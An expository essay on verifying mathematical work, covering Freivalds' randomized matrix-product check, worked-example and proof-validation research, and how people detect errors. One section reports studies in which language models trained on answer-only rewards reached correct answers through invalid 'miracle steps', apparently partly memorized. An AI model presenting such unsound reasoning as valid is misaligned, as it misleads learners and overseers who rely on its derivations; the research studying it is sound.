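Exactly half of the vectors r expose the error, and at least half will expose any wrong product, whatever its size. Let D = AB - C. The test checks whether Dr is zero. If the product is right, D is all zeros and every r passes. If it is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Fix every entry of r except the j-th. Row i of Dr is then some number s if the j-th entry is 0, and s + d if it is 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero. This holds for any choice of the other entries, so a random r of 0s and 1s exposes the error with a probability of at least 1/2.

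A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and k trials with independent vectors with probability at most 2<sup>-k</sup>. Ten trials bring this below one in a thousand, and 20 below one in a million. A correct product always passes, provided the checker makes no mistakes. Each trial takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 6n² operations. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 trials take about 120 million operations, compared with two billion for recomputing the product by the usual method. *Maverick* (2026) notes that the test saves no work for solutions of Ax = b, because substitution is already a single matrix-vector multiplication.

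The test also catches conceptual errors, because it does not depend on how the writer got C. For the A and B above, the false rule (AB)² = A²B² gives the matrix with rows (5 2) and (2 1). With r = (1, 0), multiplying r by B, A, B and A in turn gives (5, 3), but multiplying r by the claimed matrix gives (5, 2). Only r = (0, 0) would miss this error.

Checking a few entries at random works badly when errors are rare. If one entry of a 100 × 100 product is wrong, recomputing a random entry has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, while one trial of Freivalds' test has a 1 in 2 chance of detecting the error.

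The vector r also needs to be random, because always using r = (1, 1, ..., 1) only compares row sums, and errors within a row can cancel. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives an example where the errors in a row are 1 and -1, which (1, 1) misses and (1, 0) exposes. Anyone who knew r in advance could also choose a wrong C that passes, so an overseer should draw r only after the model has given its answer.

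Row sums are enough if at most one entry is wrong, as would happen after a single slip in the last stage of a multiplication. In the example, the second row of C adds up to 3 instead of 2, and so does the second column. The entry where that row and column meet must be 1 too large, so the checker can also correct it. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) gives a method for this case that needs no random numbers and takes about n² steps.

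When the entries are small whole numbers, a checker can be certain in every case without doing the full multiplication, by using a vector such as r = (1, 100). Multiplying (2 1) by r gives 102, in which both entries are still readable, so they cannot cancel. Bennett and colleagues describe a general version of this method. It needs few operations, but the numbers get longer as the matrix grows, so the total work on their digits is again about n³.

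Chen proves that, for real numbers of any size, a check that is never wrong cannot take substantially fewer steps than multiplying. Chen shows that one can turn the arithmetic in any such check into a way of approximating matrix products as closely as one likes, with at most 30 times as many multiplications as the check has steps. In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof, along with a version in the proof language Lean, that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n<sup>9/4</sup>, apart from arbitrarily small changes in the exponent. Many researchers had expected n², according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). If n² had been right, a check that is never wrong might have needed hardly more steps than Freivalds' test. The gap between n² and n<sup>9/4</sup> is a factor of ten at n = 10,000, ignoring constants,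 so the result matters more for theory than for checking homework.

People also make mistakes while checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model this mathematically for a person who checks a language model's claim in several rounds. Each extra round makes a false claim less likely to pass, but gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. Someone who carries out each round of Freivalds' test correctly 98% of the time will complete five rounds without a mistake only about 90% of the time. In the paper's matrix product example, five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while direct multiplication with the same total effort does not. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed the difficulty of each task and did not measure it on people.

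### What these checks miss

Computers usually store numbers to a limited number of digits, so Ax and b seldom match exactly and a program checking them has to allow small differences. This means a wrong answer can pass the check. For example, the system x + y = 2, x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 has the solution (1, 1). Substituting (2, 0) gives 2 and 2, which is off by only 0.0001 in the second equation, although both unknowns are off by 1. Exact fractions avoid the problem and are usually manageable for textbook systems.

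Substitution also tests an answer only against the equations the checker uses. Six of Tatira's students copied jumbled coefficients into the wrong columns. If they had solved the resulting system correctly, their answer would have passed a check against their own matrix. Slip B's answer passes too if the reader substitutes it into the derivation's later rows. The reader has to check the answer against the original problem and, if that problem is in words, decide whether the equations describe it correctly.

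Some tasks, such as proving a rule for all square matrices, have no final answer that a student can check by substitution. No number of successful examples would prove the rule. Trying a few matrices that are not diagonal or otherwise special is still worthwhile, because one counterexample is enough to refute a false rule. To confirm a proof, someone has to check the steps, either by reading them or by translating them into a language that a formal proof checker can process.

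### Right answers from invalid steps

Even a complete check of the answer does not show that the derivation is valid. Suppose a student row-reduces a matrix to triangular form and reads its eigenvalues off the diagonal. For the matrix with rows (2 0) and (3 5), this gives 2 and 5, which the eigenvectors (1, -1) and (0, 1) confirm. But the method is invalid because row operations generally change eigenvalues. For the matrix with rows (2 1) and (1 2), it gives 2 and 1.5, while the eigenvalues are 3 and 1.

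Language models also produce such derivations. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small baseline model by rewarding only correct final answers, then sorted 131 flaws found in its solutions with correct answers. The most common type, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

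In 21 cases the right expression appeared after steps that did not lead to it. The researchers call these "miracle steps" and suspect that the model had partly memorized the answers. When they made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and for 63% of those with other types of flaw.

Stronger models also reached some correct answers through unsound reasoning when tested on 32 questions that the researchers had picked because the small model had never solved them validly. This was true of 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, and newer models have since replaced both.

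An overseer who only needs the answer can ignore an invalid step if the answer has passed a check that only a correct answer can pass. If a wrong answer could also pass, the steps still matter as evidence for the answer. They also matter if the overseer wants to use the model on problems whose answers nobody can check, because a method that worked by coincidence may fail there. Answer-based rewards in training also reinforce invalid steps. Mang and colleagues made miracle steps 71% less frequent by rewarding whole solutions according to a marking scheme for each problem.

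For a learner, the invalid step matters even if the answer is known to be correct. The student who used the false eigenvalue method got one exercise right but will get the next one wrong, and the successful check may well have made the method seem more trustworthy.

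## What has research on worked examples found?

Novices who study worked examples usually do better on a later test than novices who only solve problems. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect and have studied it since the 1980s, mostly with correct solutions that learners had no reason to doubt. The experiments show a lot about how people learn from a written derivation, but very few tested whether readers would notice a wrong step.

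### The first experiments

In the early 1980s, John Sweller, a psychologist in Sydney, gave students puzzles that involved turning one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. As Sweller later recalled, the only solution to each puzzle was to alternate the two moves. For instance, 15 becomes 45, then 16, then 48, then 19. Students could solve the puzzles by comparing each number with the goal, but they learned little about the alternation rule.

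This conflicted with mathematics teaching, which relied heavily on practice. *Learning from Examples*, a review of the field by Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), quotes a professor who said in 1959 that the best way for children to learn to solve problems is to get lots of problems to solve.

Sweller and Cooper (1985), in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, tested replacing some problem solving with worked examples. Students had to rearrange equations, for example to express a in terms of the other letters when a = af + c. They all first saw a few solved examples. One group then worked through pairs of similar problems, studying a written solution to one and solving the other. The comparison group solved every problem. Both groups then took the same test without any examples to look at.

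The students who had studied examples solved similar test problems faster and with fewer errors. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, they took about half as long and made a fifth as many errors when both groups had the same study time. But they had no advantage on problems with a different structure. In a later study, Cooper and Sweller gave students more time to learn, and the example group then did better on unfamiliar problems too.

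A similar limit may lie behind the difficulty that Tatira's students had in interpreting the last row of a reduced matrix.

The order of examples and problems also matters. Trafton and Reiser found in 1993 that students learned best when they solved a similar problem immediately after each example. Students who studied all the examples first and solved all the problems later did worst. A student who asks an AI tutor for ten solutions in a row is closer to the group that did worst.

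### Limited working memory

The usual explanation of the effect is that working memory can hold only a few things at once. A novice who tries to solve the running system has to keep track of the current rows, the form they should end up in, and the operations that might get them there. The novice may well find the answer, but has little capacity left to notice which operation suits which kind of matrix. In a worked example, the writer has already chosen the operations, so the reader can concentrate on that pattern.

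With enough examples, the reader builds schemas, which are structures in long-term memory that let a person recognise a type of problem and recall how to solve it. Someone with a schema for row reduction sees "clear the first column" as a single step, where a novice sees eight or more numbers. In one experiment, Sweller and Cooper compared students in Years 9 and 11 with university mathematics students. The more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different methods.

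Researchers call this explanation cognitive load theory. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples on learning and (meta-)cognitive load* explains that the theory separates load caused by the subject's complexity from extraneous load, which does not help learning. Prior knowledge reduces the first kind, because a familiar combination of elements takes up less working memory. Teachers can reduce extraneous load by changing how they present the material.

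A badly presented example can lose its advantage over problem solving. Atkinson and colleagues describe an experiment by Tarmizi and Sweller in which students studied geometry solutions with the explanation printed separately from the diagram. These students did no better on the test than students who had only solved problems, and they took longer. When the researchers wrote the explanations into the diagram, the examples helped again. A tutor explaining row reduction can do much the same by writing each operation next to the row it changes, instead of describing them in a paragraph below the matrices.

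The worked-example effect is better established than the cognitive load explanation for it. Researchers have asked learners to rate the different kinds of load separately, but the results have been inconsistent. A novice may not be able to tell whether a lesson is hard because of its subject or its layout.

If the account is right, though, learning from a derivation differs from checking it. To check the second step of the running example, a reader has to multiply row 1 by three, subtract the result from row 3, and compare the four new entries with those on the page. A learner who trusts the step can skip this arithmetic and think about why the writer used row 1. *The Role of Worked Examples in Supporting Early Math Learning* makes the related point that a learner has to follow every step of a subtraction to find a forgotten carry.

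### An algebra workbook with examples

*The effect of worked examples on student learning and error anticipation in algebra* (Barbieri, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports a classroom experiment with 75 American eighth-graders, usually 13 or 14 years old, in four algebra classes. Two teachers each taught one class with the ordinary workbook and one with an adapted version, and gave both classes the same lessons.

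The researchers replaced about half of the homework problems in the adapted workbook with solutions by fictitious students. Some solutions were correct, some were incorrect and marked as such, and some were incomplete, so the reader had to finish them. The incorrect ones showed common misunderstandings of algebra. The researchers deliberately left out careless arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 3 = 5. Many of the solutions came with a question asking the reader to explain part of the solution.

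The classes used the workbooks for about two months. The students took the same test before and after, with 21 questions on the meaning of algebraic expressions and nine on solving equations and similar tasks. A final question asked them to name two mistakes a seventh-grader might make in solving 5x - 2 = 8. The researchers counted an answer as specific if it fitted the equation, such as subtracting 2 from both sides instead of adding it. Answers like "putting random numbers" did not count.

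| | Examples, before | Examples, after | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average algebra score | 42% | 57% | 40% | 46% |
| Specific mistakes named | 0.78 | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| Different kinds of specific mistake named | 0.70 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 1.32 |

The example classes improved by 15 percentage points in algebra and the ordinary classes by 6. If the workbooks were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But that calculation treats the students as independent, and the researchers assigned workbooks to whole classes. With only two classes in each group, one unusually good or bad class could account for some of the difference.

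The results on mistakes are weaker. The example classes gained more in the number of specific mistakes they named, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They gained significantly more in the number of different kinds of mistakes, but they had started lower, and the two groups ended close together, at 1.46 and 1.32 kinds. Both results come from a single question that asked for only two answers.

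Students who named more specific mistakes after the unit also tended to have higher algebra scores, with correlations slightly above 0.4. Knowing more algebra may help students foresee mistakes, or thinking about mistakes may help them learn algebra. Foreseeing a mistake in an unsolved equation is also different from checking a solution. A student could know that people often subtract 2 when they should add it and still overlook that mistake in a neat solution.

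### The average effect

Researchers combine experiments like this one in a meta-analysis, which calculates an average effect across many studies. Because the studies use different tests, their raw scores are not comparable. A common solution is to divide the difference between two groups by the spread of the scores:

g = J × (mean of the example group - mean of the comparison group) / pooled standard deviation

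The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within both groups. J is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 - 3/(4N - 9), where N is the total number of students. With 75 students, J is 0.99, so it barely changes the result.

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, found an average effect size of g = 0.48 in favour of worked examples. They screened 8,033 abstracts and included the 43 articles that met their criteria. These articles reported 55 studies, ranging from elementary school to university, and 181 effect sizes, since one study can include several tests or groups.

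On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.48 is a lead of about 10 points. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average student in the example group does better than about 68% of the comparison group. According to the University of Delaware, where three of the four researchers worked, the comparison was with more standard practices, such as solving practice problems. The effect was similar whether students used the examples to learn something new or to practise it. But it is an average, and the individual studies did not all agree, as noted by Learning and the Brain, which organises conferences for teachers.

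Studies that used only correct examples found larger effects than studies that used incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones. Studies that added self-explanation prompts, which ask the learner to explain the steps, found smaller effects than studies without them.

One possible reason for the second result is that answering a prompt takes time and working memory that the learner needs for the example. Another is that the studies with prompts differed in other ways, such as the age of the students or the difficulty of the topic, since a meta-analysis does not assign prompts to studies at random. The result concerns prompts attached to examples, so it does not settle whether training students to explain proofs to themselves is useful.

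### Examples with mistakes in them

Studies of erroneous examples are the part of this research most relevant to checking, because the learner at least sees a wrong step. In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers. They found a small positive average effect on learning (g = 0.136). On the test with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a lead of less than three points, and the average student in the erroneous-example group does better than about 55% of the comparison group.

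Alemdag and colleagues included experiments that compared erroneous examples with correct ones, which is a harder test than comparing them with ordinary practice. The gap between 0.48 and 0.136 therefore doesn't mean that correct examples work three and a half times as well as erroneous ones.

Erroneous examples also helped more when learners got an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. A learner can copy a correct solution successfully without explaining it, but a wrong step is of little use until the learner understands what is wrong with it. This difference may explain why prompts helped with erroneous examples, despite the finding that they reduce the benefit of worked examples. For instance, a student who sees (AB)² = A²B² crossed out may remember only that the formula is false. Learning why it is false would help the student avoid the same mistake with (AB)³.

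Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, looked for reasons why studying mistakes might help. They analysed written work from an earlier experiment with 206 algebra students, whom the experimenters had randomly assigned to four kinds of homework within each class:

- correct solutions, with prompts to explain why they worked
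- correct solutions, with questions about a mistake that someone might make
- incorrect solutions, with prompts to explain the error
- problems to solve, without examples

All three kinds of example improved students' understanding of algebraic expressions more than problem solving did. Only the group with incorrect solutions became better at solving equations than the problem-solving group, but it was not clearly better than the other two example groups. Students who had examples made fewer of the targeted errors in their own written practice, which statistically accounted for their better understanding. Those who explained errors wrote more about the principles behind the procedures, which may partly explain their results on equations.

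The effect of a mistake in a worked example also depends on whether the learner has to find it. Große and Renkl (2007) gave students correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. As Barbieri and colleagues summarise the results, students with little prior knowledge benefited less from having to find errors than students who knew more. When Große and Renkl marked the errors, novices did significantly better, but marking made no difference to advanced students. This is probably because finding an error requires much of the knowledge that the example is supposed to teach.

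Marked errors may be especially useful to weaker students, according to an experiment by Barbieri and Booth (2016) with eighth-graders learning algebra. However, the What Works Clearinghouse, which assesses education research for the US government, reviewed the paper, *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra*, in 2026. It accepted the trial only with reservations because many students had dropped out.

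### Guidance that hinders people who know the topic

The worked-example effect occurs mainly in novices. Atkinson and colleagues explain this with a model in which people acquire a skill in overlapping stages. Learners first imitate known examples, then form rules they can put into words. They then need practice to become fast and to work without reciting the rules, and eventually they remember many solutions directly. Examples are most useful while learners are imitating or just starting to form rules.

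Guidance that helps novices can make people who know the topic learn less. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less (d = 0.428). The measure d is much like g, without the small-sample correction. The reversal was strongest in higher education, where most people learn linear algebra.

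Someone who can already row-reduce a matrix has a method in long-term memory, so a full written solution gives them more to read and match with that method. Motivation may also play a part, because people who know a topic can find close guidance restrictive.

Expertise is a matter of degree, and the same person can be an expert at one step of a derivation and a novice at another. A third-year student may find the row operations trivial but need help working out which values of a parameter give infinitely many solutions. The "support" in the meta-analysis also covers more than written solutions. The effect is therefore a reason to adjust the amount of detail to the reader, but the averages do not show exactly how much detail a particular reader needs.

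All of these results concern how much people learn. An expert who checks a derivation for someone else does not need to learn from it, so a step that is redundant for learning may still be useful as evidence. If a model skips from the original matrix to the final one, the expert has less to read but may have to reconstruct the calculation to locate an error.

### Test scores are not detection rates

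The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples*, an introduction for teachers, describes the typical experiment as a learning phase followed by a test on the same mathematics. The test measures what learners can do afterwards, not how many errors they would have caught in the solutions they studied, and in most experiments those solutions contained no errors. Readers therefore can't convert a g of 0.48 into a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

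A student can learn from a worked solution without checking it well. Suppose a tutor solves the running system with clear explanations but makes slip B, the missing minus sign. A student may learn from it when to use each row operation and solve the next system correctly, without ever noticing that the tutor's answer was wrong. This student would count as a success in an ordinary worked-example experiment. Another student may check the solution well, finding the slip by substituting the answer into the equations, but still not know how to do row reduction.

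Even experiments with erroneous examples often do not require students to find the errors. In the algebra workbook, the incorrect solutions were marked, so students had to explain an error that someone else had found.

Heemsoth and Heinze (2014) had some sixth-graders study incorrect solutions to fraction problems and others study correct ones. Those who studied incorrect solutions did better on a multiple-choice test in which they had to identify the wrong step in a solution. In 2021, Barbieri and colleagues knew of no other published worked-example study that had directly measured knowledge of what does not work.

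A student who knows that one step of a solution is wrong can choose the least plausible step, but someone reading a tutor's derivation doesn't know whether it contains an error. A test that asks only where the error is also can't measure how often students reject correct solutions, because it doesn't include any.

The source of the errors also matters. Barbieri and colleagues describe a study by Yerushalmi and Polingher (2006) in which one group of high-school physics students looked for mistakes in statements by invented students, and another looked for mistakes in answers from real exams. Most students in the first group found the mistakes, but very few in the second did. Teachers design invented mistakes to illustrate a particular misunderstanding, which probably makes them easier to recognise. A language model's errors aren't designed this way, and on small matrices they are mostly slips,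 which the algebra researchers left out of their examples.

Most of this research also involves school students, whereas people who check linear algebra are usually adults with at least some university mathematics. The limits of working memory apply to them too, but they may have better checking habits, and they read to check a derivation rather than to learn from it.

### Five predictions about checking model derivations

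These predictions are inferences from the research above, which did not test them on derivations written by AI.

1. **Knowledge of the topic will limit detection, especially of conceptual errors.** A reader who believes a false rule will accept a derivation that uses it, while catching a slip should take less knowledge of linear algebra. The findings of Große and Renkl support this prediction, although they measured learning.

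2. **People who study a derivation as a model to imitate will catch fewer errors than people who read it to judge it.** A learner benefits from taking the steps as given, and a checker has to recalculate at least some of them. This is the least certain of the five, because none of the experiments above compared the two ways of reading. Experiments with AI tutors that make mistakes can test it more directly.

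3. **Novices will need someone to point out the error.** A general warning that the tutor may be wrong should help them less than a mark next to the suspicious row, with an explanation of what is wrong there. Experts should gain less from the mark. If the mark comes from unreliable software, however, it could also lead novices to reject correct rows, since they lack the knowledge to overrule it.

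4. **Writing out every routine step will add little for experts.** They should do about as well with the main intermediate matrices and a note of the operations between them, and may check faster. Novices should find the full steps easier to follow. This prediction is about routine steps only, and an expert would still need to see a division by an expression that might be zero.

5. **Practice with erroneous examples will mainly help people catch the kinds of error they have practised on.** Sweller and Cooper's students improved only on problems with the same structure, and the average benefit of erroneous examples is small. Someone who has learned to spot false rules for matrix products may therefore still miss a lost minus sign, or eigenvalues that a model has made up.

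## How well do people find errors in written mathematics?

People miss many errors in written mathematics, even when asked to look for them. In one experiment, students accepted about half of the clearly flawed arguments they read. Research mathematicians rejected all of those arguments but disagreed about ones that left something out. Most of this research uses short proofs about whole numbers, but one small study used matrices.

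### Trainee teachers and four matrix questions

İlgün, Gedik Altun and Konyalıoğlu (2023, *Teacher Candidates' Understanding and Approaches to Errors About Matrices*) put four questions about matrix multiplication into a midterm exam for 26 trainee mathematics teachers in Türkiye. Each question presented a claim with some reasoning, and the trainees had to say whether it was right and explain any error.

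| | Claim | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong or blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If AX = B, then X = BA<sup>-1</sup> | 11 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 | A·A<sup>k-1</sup> = A<sup>k-1</sup>·A | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| 3 | (AB)² = B²A² | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | If AB = A, then B = I | 3 | 1 | 22 |

The first claim has the inverse on the wrong side. Removing A from AX requires multiplying both sides on the left by A<sup>-1</sup>, which gives X = A<sup>-1</sup>B. If B is a single column, as in the running system, BA<sup>-1</sup> is undefined.

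The third question began with a reminder that inverting a product reverses the order of its factors, as does transposing it (swapping its rows and columns). It then extended this pattern to squares, where it fails because the order of multiplication matters. The fourth claim comes from multiplying both sides of AB = A by A<sup>-1</sup>, which only works if A has an inverse. If A is the zero matrix, for example, AB = A for every B.

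The second claim is true. Both sides are k copies of A multiplied together, and the placement of the brackets doesn't change the product. İlgün and colleagues wanted the trainees to explain this, and marked all 26 answers wrong. The marking may have been too strict. One trainee justified the claim by adding the exponents. The researchers doubted that this rule holds for matrices, but it does hold for powers of a single matrix. The score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well the trainees could find errors.

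Many trainees tested the claims on numerical examples, which helped more with some claims than others. The third claim fails for most pairs of matrices, so an example usually shows that it is false. Six of the ten partly correct answers gave a counterexample but did not explain the mistake. The fourth claim holds whenever A has an inverse, and a matrix that someone makes up usually has one, so most examples appear to confirm the claim. Trainees had to look for a matrix without an inverse to refute it, as the three who answered correctly did. Every example satisfies the second claim, but eleven trainees gave an example even though it could not show why the claim is true.

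Five trainees checked the fourth solution by repeating it. They made the same unjustified use of A<sup>-1</sup> and got the same result.

The study had only 26 participants, all from one course, and an exam gives people less time and more reason to worry than homework does. The exam also gave them reason to suspect an error, which someone reading an AI tutor's solution may not have. The scores combine finding an error with explaining it, so they are not detection rates. For example, counting partly correct answers to the third question raises the number of successes from 4 to 14.

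### Eight students and four proofs

Proof validation means reading an argument in order to decide whether it proves its claim. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. The students judged four arguments, written by earlier students, for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too:

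- Argument (a) treats odd and even numbers separately, which does not help here, and contains several false equations.
- Argument (b) is a correct but awkwardly written proof. It shows that if n is not a multiple of 3, then n² is not one either.
- Argument (c) goes straight from n·n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n, without giving a reason.
- Argument (d) takes n to be a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is one. This is the converse of the theorem.

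On first reading, the students were right in 15 of 32 cases, wrong in eight and unsure in nine. Selden and Selden compare this with guessing, which is a little harsh because it counts every "unsure" as a failure. Of the 23 definite judgments, 65% were correct. But three of the four arguments were flawed, so a student who rejected all four would have scored 75%.

The students often missed errors, rejecting a flawed argument in only 10 of 24 cases (42%). None of them rejected the correct proof, although three were unsure about it.

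By the end of the interview, the detection rate had risen to 75%, still without a false alarm. The students had reread the arguments and answered questions from the interviewer, who was also their course instructor. She did not tell them which arguments were proofs, but she asked, for instance, where the letter m in argument (d) had come from, and she stopped accepting "unsure" as an answer. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from rereading alone.

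Most of the errors the students found were in individual equations. In argument (a), many spent a long time on a line with four mistakes and did not notice that the next sentence only repeated an assumption. Only two students recognised that argument (d) proved the converse, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview. Trying a problem first may help a reader see what a solution has to show, but it can also mislead. One of these two students mistakenly thought argument (a) contained her own earlier false start.

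Students also relied on whether an argument felt clear. One liked argument (d) and said she could "see it better than the rest". The students said they read proofs by carefully checking that each step followed from the previous ones, but their judgments were much less reliable than this suggests.

People can also reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an earlier study in which Alcock and Weber showed 13 mathematics students a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six students rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. The detection rate would be 46% if every rejection counted, but 15% if a legitimate reason were required.

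### How mathematicians check a step

Weber watched eight research mathematicians think aloud as they judged the same four arguments and up to four harder ones. They read 225 statements that could have been wrong. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20, and could not decide about six. Weber analysed the other 77, which a mathematician was unsure about at first and then found a reason to accept.

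In 48 of these cases, the mathematicians reasoned from general properties of the numbers involved. Only 15 of the 48 arguments were close to a full proof, and the others were informal sketches. In another 19 cases, the mathematicians relied on examples. One needed to know whether a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 could be a perfect square. He squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, saw only remainders of 0 and 1, tried 24 as well, and correctly accepted that it could not, although five examples do not prove it.

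The trainee teachers also used examples, but the mathematicians chose theirs more deliberately. In six cases, the mathematicians looked for a counterexample and accepted the statement when they could not find one. In seven, they worked through one example and saw that the same reasoning would apply to every number. But in two cases, a mathematician accepted a general claim after trying a single number.

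Even experts can fail to reach a verdict. In one of the harder arguments, a proof published in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, four of the eight mathematicians could not tell whether one step was justified.

### Tracking readers' eyes

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded eye movements because people may not know exactly how they read, and having to talk while reading may change what they do. They studied 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. The students had done well at school and had taken two semesters of calculus and linear algebra with proofs.

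The participants read six short arguments on a screen, alone and without a time limit, and judged whether each was valid. The first four were the ones Selden and Selden had used. The fifth was about the integral of 1/x. The sixth was supposed to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It depends on the claim that every number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder, which is false for 9, because its only prime factor is 3.

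| Argument | Problem | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several false steps | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | None, according to Selden and Selden | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | Main step has no justification | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | Proves the converse | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | Open to dispute | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | One false statement | 12 | 10 |

Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians detected these 100% of the time, and the students 48% of the time. This fits the prediction from the worked-example research that people detect fewer errors when they know less about the topic. But about 40% of both groups rejected the proof that Selden and Selden consider correct.

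Inglis and Alcock measured how long undergraduates and mathematicians looked at formulas and at words, and how often their eyes jumped from one line to another. The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time.

The students spent 55% of their time looking at formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about the same number of seconds on formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words. The words matter because they usually express the logic. In the fourth argument, for example, the equations are correct if n is a multiple of 3, and the mistake is the word "then" that introduces this assumption.

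Other studies also found that people give too much weight to how an argument looks. Inglis and Alcock cite research by Healy and Hoyles in which school students expected teachers to give the best marks to algebraic arguments, even nonsensical ones. Weber reports that Martin and Harel found that trainee elementary teachers would accept flawed proofs in a traditional two-column layout and reject valid ones written as paragraphs. Readers may likewise trust a derivation too much because it is neatly formatted.

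The mathematicians also moved between lines about 50% more often than the students, with 79 jumps per argument compared with 53. Most of the extra jumps were between neighbouring lines. For the sixth argument, Inglis and Alcock counted how often a reader went from a line to the one before it and back, as someone might when checking whether the second line follows from the first. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for pairs where the second line needed a justification than for pairs where it did not. The difference for students was 5.0. However, six of the eight pairs needed a justification, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect the mathematicians' greater overall movement between lines.

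Some of the mathematicians in Weber's study said that they first skim a proof to get an overview. Inglis and Alcock recorded mathematicians' eye movements and found no sign of this. On average, their mathematicians had used half of their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements did not show this. Longer proofs might give people more reason to skim.

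Eye movements show where people look and only indirectly what they think. The experiment also cannot show that moving between lines helps people find errors, because the mathematicians differed from the students in many other ways, including years of practice.

### Why experts disagree

The mathematicians all agreed about the arguments with clear mistakes and split almost evenly on the other three. Some of their objections to the second argument were about style, such as ideas in the wrong order. Objections to the fifth were more mathematical. One pointed out that the argument did not define the logarithm and the exponential function, so it was hard to know which facts about them it could use. Another thought the argument was probably valid but had many hidden assumptions.

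Weber's mathematicians had similar trouble with the missing reason in argument (c). All eight saw that the gap could be filled with the standard theorem that a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors, but they did not know whether the student who wrote the argument was allowed to assume it. Five judged the argument invalid, all with some reservations.

Inglis and Alcock suggest two explanations for such disagreements. Some readers may have noticed problems that others missed, in which case a short conversation should settle the matter. Or mathematicians may have different standards for how much a proof has to spell out. The samples were too small to show how common either is.

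These disagreements also affect measured detection rates, because measuring them requires knowing which derivations are wrong. If two experts disagree about whether a missing reason is an error, flagging it can count as a detection by one expert's standard and a false alarm by the other's. Row reduction largely avoids this problem because its rules are precise, but the problem remains in arguments about matrices in general, where the writer has to decide which facts the reader will accept without proof.

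### Three tasks in checking a step

According to Inglis and Alcock, someone who checks a proof line by line has to notice whether each step needs a justification, work out which justification the writer had in mind, and judge whether that justification is valid.

In one argument, a variation on the fourth question in the matrix study, A and B are square matrices of the same size, A is not the zero matrix, and AB = A. The conclusion is that B must be the identity matrix.

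1. Subtracting A from both sides gives AB - A = 0.
2. Therefore A(B - I) = 0.
3. Since A is not zero, B - I = 0.
4. Therefore B = I.

The first step includes its justification. The second needs a brief one, that A = AI and that a common left factor can be taken out, which is valid for matrices.

The third step is easy to pass over because "since A is not zero" sounds like a complete reason. It is only a fact about A, and the reader still has to notice that some rule must connect it to the conclusion. The writer probably had in mind the rule that if a product is zero, one of its factors must be zero, which students know from solving quadratic equations. The last task is to judge that rule. It is true for numbers and false for matrices, as this example shows:

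```
A = 1 0      B = 1 0      B - I = 0 0
    0 0          0 5              0 4
```

Here A(B - I) is zero, although neither A nor B - I is. AB equals A, and B is not the identity.

A generous reader can make a mistake on the second task. The third step would be valid if A had an inverse, because one could then multiply both sides by it. A reader who knows this may supply that reason without noticing that the assumption that A has an inverse appears nowhere in the argument, and so confirm a different theorem. Knowing more linear algebra does not always prevent this mistake, because it makes such a repair easier to think of.

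A reader who checks only the formulas will also find little wrong here, because each equation looks reasonable. The error is in the step from the second line to the third. The mathematicians may have been checking steps like this when they looked back and forth between neighbouring lines.

When every operation in a row reduction is labeled, the first two tasks are already done. A label such as "Subtract twice row 1 from row 2" gives the justification, so the reader only has to check the new row. The conclusion about the number of solutions usually has no such label, so the reader has to do all three tasks.

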